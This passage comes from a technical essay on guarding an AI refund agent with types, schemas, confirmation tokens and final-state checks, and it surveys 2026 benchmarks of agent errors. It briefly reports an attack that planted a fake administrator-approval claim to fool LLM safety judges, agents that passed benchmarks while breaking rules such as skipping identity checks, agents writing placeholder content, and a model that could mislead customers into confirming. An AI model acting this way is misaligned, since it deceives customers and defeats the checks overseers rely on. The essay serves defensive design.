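An attacker can also raise β. When Ray inserted a short claim of administrator approval into the text that the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Stricter settings block more harmless requests. With one such setting, the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 percent of harmful requests but blocked 78 percent of harmless ones. These tests used short instructions with no surrounding conversation, so the figures for a refund agent could be quite different.

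LeanGuard's treatment of consent relies on a judged premise of this kind. Its proofs guarantee that a matching, unused confirmation exists before the call runs. In the experiments, however, a language model acted as the confirmation screen, and an audit found that the model had generated some confirmations incorrectly.

The guarantee therefore depends on how the rule combines the model's judgment with the conditions that code checks. Let C be those conditions and J the model's verdict. If the harness pays only when C ∧ J is true, every payment satisfies C, however often the judge is wrong. An incorrect "no" delays a customer, and an incorrect "yes" leaves the shop no worse off than it would be without the judge. If the harness pays when C ∨ J is true, one incorrect "yes" can release the money even when C is false, so the proof about C no longer protects the payment.

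## Errors that no type can catch

Even if the shop has encoded all its rules correctly and the harness enforces every one, the model can still issue the wrong refund without breaking any of them. For example, if a customer has two orders, the model might refund the one they wanted to keep.

### Right type, wrong value

Wrong values seem to be much more common than wrong types. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes software from Apple that reads an MCP server's specification and writes test scenarios for agents, including the tool calls a correct agent should make. A language model graded 391 records of these scenarios and flagged an argument's value in 240 of them and an argument's type in 46. A second grader, from another company, flagged 252 and 42.

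Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, wrote all the scenarios, and nobody ran the calls on a real server, so these numbers don't describe agents at work. The graders were also told to mark down the type whenever the value was wrong, so the type errors may be overcounted. But some of the examples show why types would not have helped. Seven of the tools for the version control system Git have a parameter called `ref`, which names a version of the code. One tool starts from that version, and another compares something with it. Any existing version is legal in both, so a type that required an existing version would still accept the wrong one.

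Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, found similar errors in agents that did run. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company in which 11 agents handle IT incidents, personnel cases, customer service and approvals. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 percent of the 300 tasks. Agents often chose the right tool but gave an argument a value with the wrong business meaning. For example, a software incident was categorized as "inquiry-help", and a help article was linked to an incident as "suggested" instead of "applied". The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them.

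A stricter schema would have caught some of these errors. In the first example, the agent left out the category and the system filled in a default. Marking the field as `required` prevents this. In the second, the agent used a field name that the tool did not have, which `additionalProperties: false` rejects. But "inquiry-help" and "suggested" are legal values, so an agent that has to choose a value can still choose them wrongly.

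*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) classified 78 percent of the failures on tau2-bench's airline tasks as silent, meaning that the database was wrong although the transcript looked clean. In some of these failures, the agent broke a written policy that code could have enforced, so the share that no type could catch is smaller.

### Six classes

A call that satisfies every encoded rule, or the lack of a call, can be wrong in at least six ways:

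- The call names a valid target, but not the one the customer meant.
- The tool is permitted but doesn't serve the request.
- The agent never makes a call that the task needs.
- Free text in the call, such as a reason, is false.
- The agent misreads what a tool returned.
- The data is wrong at its source.

We can check whether this list is complete by comparing it with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which sorts the error categories of 27 papers into six clusters. One of those papers, ToolScan, names seven kinds of tool error. A schema can exclude four of them: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and malformed output. A fifth is repeated calls, which single-use confirmations prevent for payments. That leaves missing calls and wrong argument values, which include wrong targets and false text.

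ToolScan has no category for misread results, but another taxonomy in the synthesis does, and so do *APEX-Accounting* (2026) and *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which covers legal agents. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) separates tools that don't fit the user's intent from arguments with the wrong meaning. None of these tool taxonomies has a category for data that is wrong at its source, presumably because they classify only the agent's mistakes.

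The synthesis also covers long tasks, coordination between agents, and hostile text planted where an agent will read it. These are causes of errors, and the resulting calls still fall into the classes above. Planning errors are harder to classify. An agent might refund the headphones and also send a replacement, when either alone would have been fine. A rule about the whole history can forbid the combination if somebody thinks to write it. Otherwise, the second call is a permitted one that doesn't serve the request. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently, so the comparison supports the list but can't prove it complete.

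Most of these errors defeat types for the same reason. Let d(s) be all the data that the harness can evaluate in a situation s, including the call itself. Suppose there are two situations with

d(s) = d(s′), where the call is right in s and wrong in s′.

Every check returns the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Sometimes the deciding fact is in the conversation, but it is written in ordinary prose. A second model can then judge it, though such judges make errors.

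### The customer's other order

A customer ordered headphones in March and again in May, and wants to return the May pair, but the model enters the March order number. `findOwnedOrder` succeeds, the amount is within the balance, and the money would go to the original card. The same call would have been correct if the customer had wanted to return the March pair.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested this kind of error with 60 office tasks, many of which involved several similar people, documents or meetings. In 1,800 runs with five models, no agent chose the wrong tool. Agents that had to act chose the wrong target in 24 to 26 percent of runs. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Models nearly always picked the wrong calendar event when the right one depended on its date, but they never confused similar customer accounts.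 Some requests were also ambiguous, and any action on those counted as an error, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary requests.

Only the customer knows the deciding fact, and customers often don't state it. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from requests, so the agent had to infer them from context or ask. The average success rate of five commercial models fell from 42.9 to 23.5 percent, a larger drop than for any other difficult behavior in the test, including contradictory or hostile requests.

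### A refund instead of a replacement

Condition 7 fails when the customer wants working headphones but the agent refunds the broken pair. A refund is right for many customers with broken headphones, so no rule about the order or the product can exclude it.

In EntCollabBench, agents sometimes took a similar but wrong action after a search failed. One agent had to update an existing incident, INC_051. It gave the incident's ID to a search tool that expected an incident number, which has a different format. The search found nothing, so the agent created a new incident, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email and scheduled a meeting, all based on the wrong incident.

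A richer type for the search tool, with a `pattern` for incident numbers, could have helped at the start, because the agent would have received a format error instead of an empty result. But creating an incident is a legitimate action, and the creation tool's type can't show that this task called for an update.

### Calls that never come

A type restricts only the calls that an agent makes, so it cannot check a call that the agent omits. How the harness can handle a missing call depends on whether the agent makes another call afterward.

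When a customer reports a duplicate charge, an agent might refund it without first checking that it is a duplicate. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Evidence to Action* for their benchmark, SafeActBench, in which an agent must gather the evidence for an action before taking it. They tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. When agents acted in single-action tasks, they did so before they had all the evidence 37 to 67 percent of the time. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten model-harness combinations succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. In a further test, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, and three agents still acted in about half of the runs.

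Types can catch this kind of omission, because the missing lookup comes before an action. A smart constructor for the duplicate check is enough.

A precondition is checked only when the agent makes a call, so it cannot catch a call that the agent leaves out. In SafeActBench's tasks with several actions, agents carried out only some of them in 10 to 33 percent of runs. The wording of a request can itself cause an omission. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that when the same office tasks were worded formally, the share in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4 to 12.2 percent. *FAMA* (2026) lists a similar error, in which the agent gets the customer's confirmation but never carries out the action. In the shop, the model might apologize, promise a refund and end the conversation without calling `refund`, which breaks none of the conditions on that tool.

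### Invented text

Suppose the shop adds a `reason` field to the refund tool. A customer returns the headphones because they changed their mind, and the model writes "arrived damaged". The refund may be correct, but the shop might bill the supplier for the damage. A type can require a nonempty string or one of five listed reasons, but "arrived damaged" would satisfy either requirement.

Making a field required can lead a model to invent a value for it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one when they should have asked for it. Under strict decoding, a model that starts the call has to put something in the field.

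In one EntCollabBench example, an agent had to create a file with database code from a shared document, but it never fetched the document and wrote a placeholder comment instead. Another agent reported that it lacked the material for a set of operating instructions, then wrote generic ones. Both created a file, as the task required, but with the wrong contents.

A harness could require the reason to be an exact quotation from the customer's messages, which is easy to test and excludes anything the customer never wrote. But the words "arrived damaged" also occur in "I'm not saying it arrived damaged", and a customer who does claim damage may be lying.

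### Misread results and wrong records

The lookup tool returns a total of 8,000 cents and 3,000 already refunded. The model mistakes the 3,000 for the amount still available and offers it to the customer, who accepts. The amount is positive, within the balance and confirmed, so the call satisfies conditions 1 to 6, but the customer gets 2,000 cents less than the 5,000 still available. The balance check doesn't catch this error because it only rejects refunds that are too large.

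Other misreadings are just as simple. *LexAgentHallu* gives the examples of a model that misreads the year 2018 as 2008 and one that reads only the first of five statutes. *FAMA* describes agents that attribute a value to the wrong item when a result lists several.

Agents that write typed programs don't have to copy the number, but they can still choose the wrong variable. In the Scala example, `refund(order, order.refunded)` compiles and requests a refund of 3,000 cents, which is also within the balance.

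Sometimes the agent reads the data correctly, but the data is wrong. A warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, and the database records that the headphones came back. The harness finds the recorded return and pays the refund. A proof that every refund follows a recorded return would still be valid, because it doesn't cover whether the record is accurate. Wrong data can also make the harness refuse a refund that the customer deserves, such as when a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house and marks it as delivered.

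The shop could reduce this risk by also weighing each returned parcel and having the payment function's type require evidence from both the scan and the scale. If 1 percent of scans are wrong and the scale misses 2 percent of those, 0.02 percent of returns have a wrong scan that the scale also misses. Neither check catches a customer who sends back a brick that weighs the same as the product.

### Confirmation tokens

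These classes of error might be easier to catch if the harness could collect better data. For example, it can record part of a customer's intention in a database when the customer clicks. A *confirmation token*, like `Session<Confirmed>` in Rust, is a single-use record that the customer approved one exact call.

The token also gives the customer a chance to catch a wrong order or a wrong tool. How good a chance depends on the text beside the button. Let t(a) be the text that the harness generates for a call a, and let a* be the call the customer wants. Even a careful customer can notice the mistake only if

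t(a) ≠ t(a*).

The text "Refund $50.00 for your headphones" fits both the March order and the May order, so a click doesn't show which one the customer meant. To test for this, the harness can generate the text for each of the customer's other orders and, if two texts are the same, add a detail such as the date. Adding detail also helps when the model misreads a result. If the button reads "Refund $30.00 of the $50.00 available", the customer can see that the model has offered too little.

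But a customer may click without reading, or may not remember which pair came in March. If the shop's catalog lists the wrong product under an order, the harness's description will match the record but name the wrong product. The model can also mislead the customer by writing, for example, "Please confirm so that we can send you a new pair" above a refund button. A customer who trusts the chat may click, and the token is then valid and all the proofs about it hold.

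Agents that ask before acting can also ask too often. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested two gates that let an agent act only when it had clearly identified the target. Neither gate let the agent act on a wrong target, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one gate and 26 percent with the other. The more permissive gate stopped the agent in 68 percent of runs, although only about 8 percent of runs involved a truly ambiguous request. The test counted each question as an unfinished task, even though a real customer could have answered it. Still, customers who are questioned about most of their requests will probably pay less attention to each question.

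### A required final state

An omission leaves no call to check, but it does leave a state. The harness can refuse to close a conversation until certain conditions hold, as Agent-C does with open files. For the refund, every confirmation token c must satisfy

paid(c) ∨ withdrawn(c).

This catches an agent that gets a confirmation but then doesn't act on it. The shop can add other duties in the same way, such as sending the customer a message for each payment.

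The method works only for requests that have been recorded. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on the headphones and a new invoice for a different order, and the model handles only the refund. No token exists for the invoice, so the final state looks complete. A second model could read the conversation and list the customer's requests, but it might also miss the invoice. The shop could also let customers tick their requests on a form at the start, which works as long as the form includes what they want. Benchmarks avoid the problem because they come with an expected final database, which a shop doesn't have for a live conversation.

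An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking the rules, as in the tau-bench runs that earned full reward despite an unconfirmed change. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to check tau2-bench runs against the rules in the agent's prompt. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned full marks, 48 broke at least one rule. Most of its violations were harmless, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. But they also found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. For payments, a check at the end of the conversation can only supplement the checks before each call.

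### Narrower tools

A developer can also take choices away from the model. A tool like `refund_remaining(order)` takes no amount, so a model that misreads the balance can't refund the wrong amount. If the harness fixes the destination as the original payment method, the model can't choose a gift card that the customer didn't want. If only one of the customer's orders is eligible for a refund, the tool doesn't need an order number either.

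At that point only one refund call is possible, but the model can still make it when the customer wants a replacement, or fail to make it when the customer wants the money back. Narrowing the tool further can't remove this choice. The harness could decide whether to make the call instead, but it would then need a way to determine what the customer wants.

Narrow tools can also exclude the right call. A customer with scratched headphones may be happy to keep them for a refund of 1,000 cents, but `refund_remaining` pays 5,000 or nothing. The developer could add a tool for partial refunds, but then the model has to choose between the two, and long lists of tools make some models more likely to choose wrongly. In EntCollabBench, an agent without the tool for creating incidents could not have created INC_101. But other tasks require new incidents, so the harness would have to determine which kind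 of task it had, and only the text of the request contains that information.

Narrowing a tool is still worthwhile when the shop's policy already determines the answer, as it often does for where a refund goes, but when the answer depends on the customer, narrowing only reduces the number of possible errors.

The table below lists the devices for the seven conditions. Checks marked "at compile time" cover the harness code, and the other checks cover the actual call.

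| Condition | Device that secures it | When it is checked | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive whole number of cents | JSON Schema, enforced by strict decoding or a validator | while the model writes, or when the call arrives | 50 cents paid for a fifty-dollar refund |
| 2. Within the balance | a refinement type on `refund`, and a database statement that tests and updates the balance together | at compile time, and at payment | a smaller amount than the customer is owed |
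| 3. Customer's own order | a smart constructor that looks up the order with the session's customer ID | at compile time, and when the call arrives | the customer's other order |
| 4. Identity verified first | typestate on the session, and a comparison with the code sent to the customer | at compile time, and when the customer enters the code | a thief with the customer's phone |
| 5. Permitted destination | a type that lists only the original payment method and the customer's own gift cards | at compile time, and when the harness looks up the method or card | a gift card for a customer who wanted the money on their card |
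| 6. Customer agreed | a single-use confirmation token tied to the displayed call | at the click, and again at payment | a customer who didn't read or understand the text |
| 7. What the customer wants and needs | no device secures it; confirmation tokens, a required final state and narrower tools each help | during the conversation and at its end | the wrong remedy, requests that nobody recorded, and decisions based on false records |
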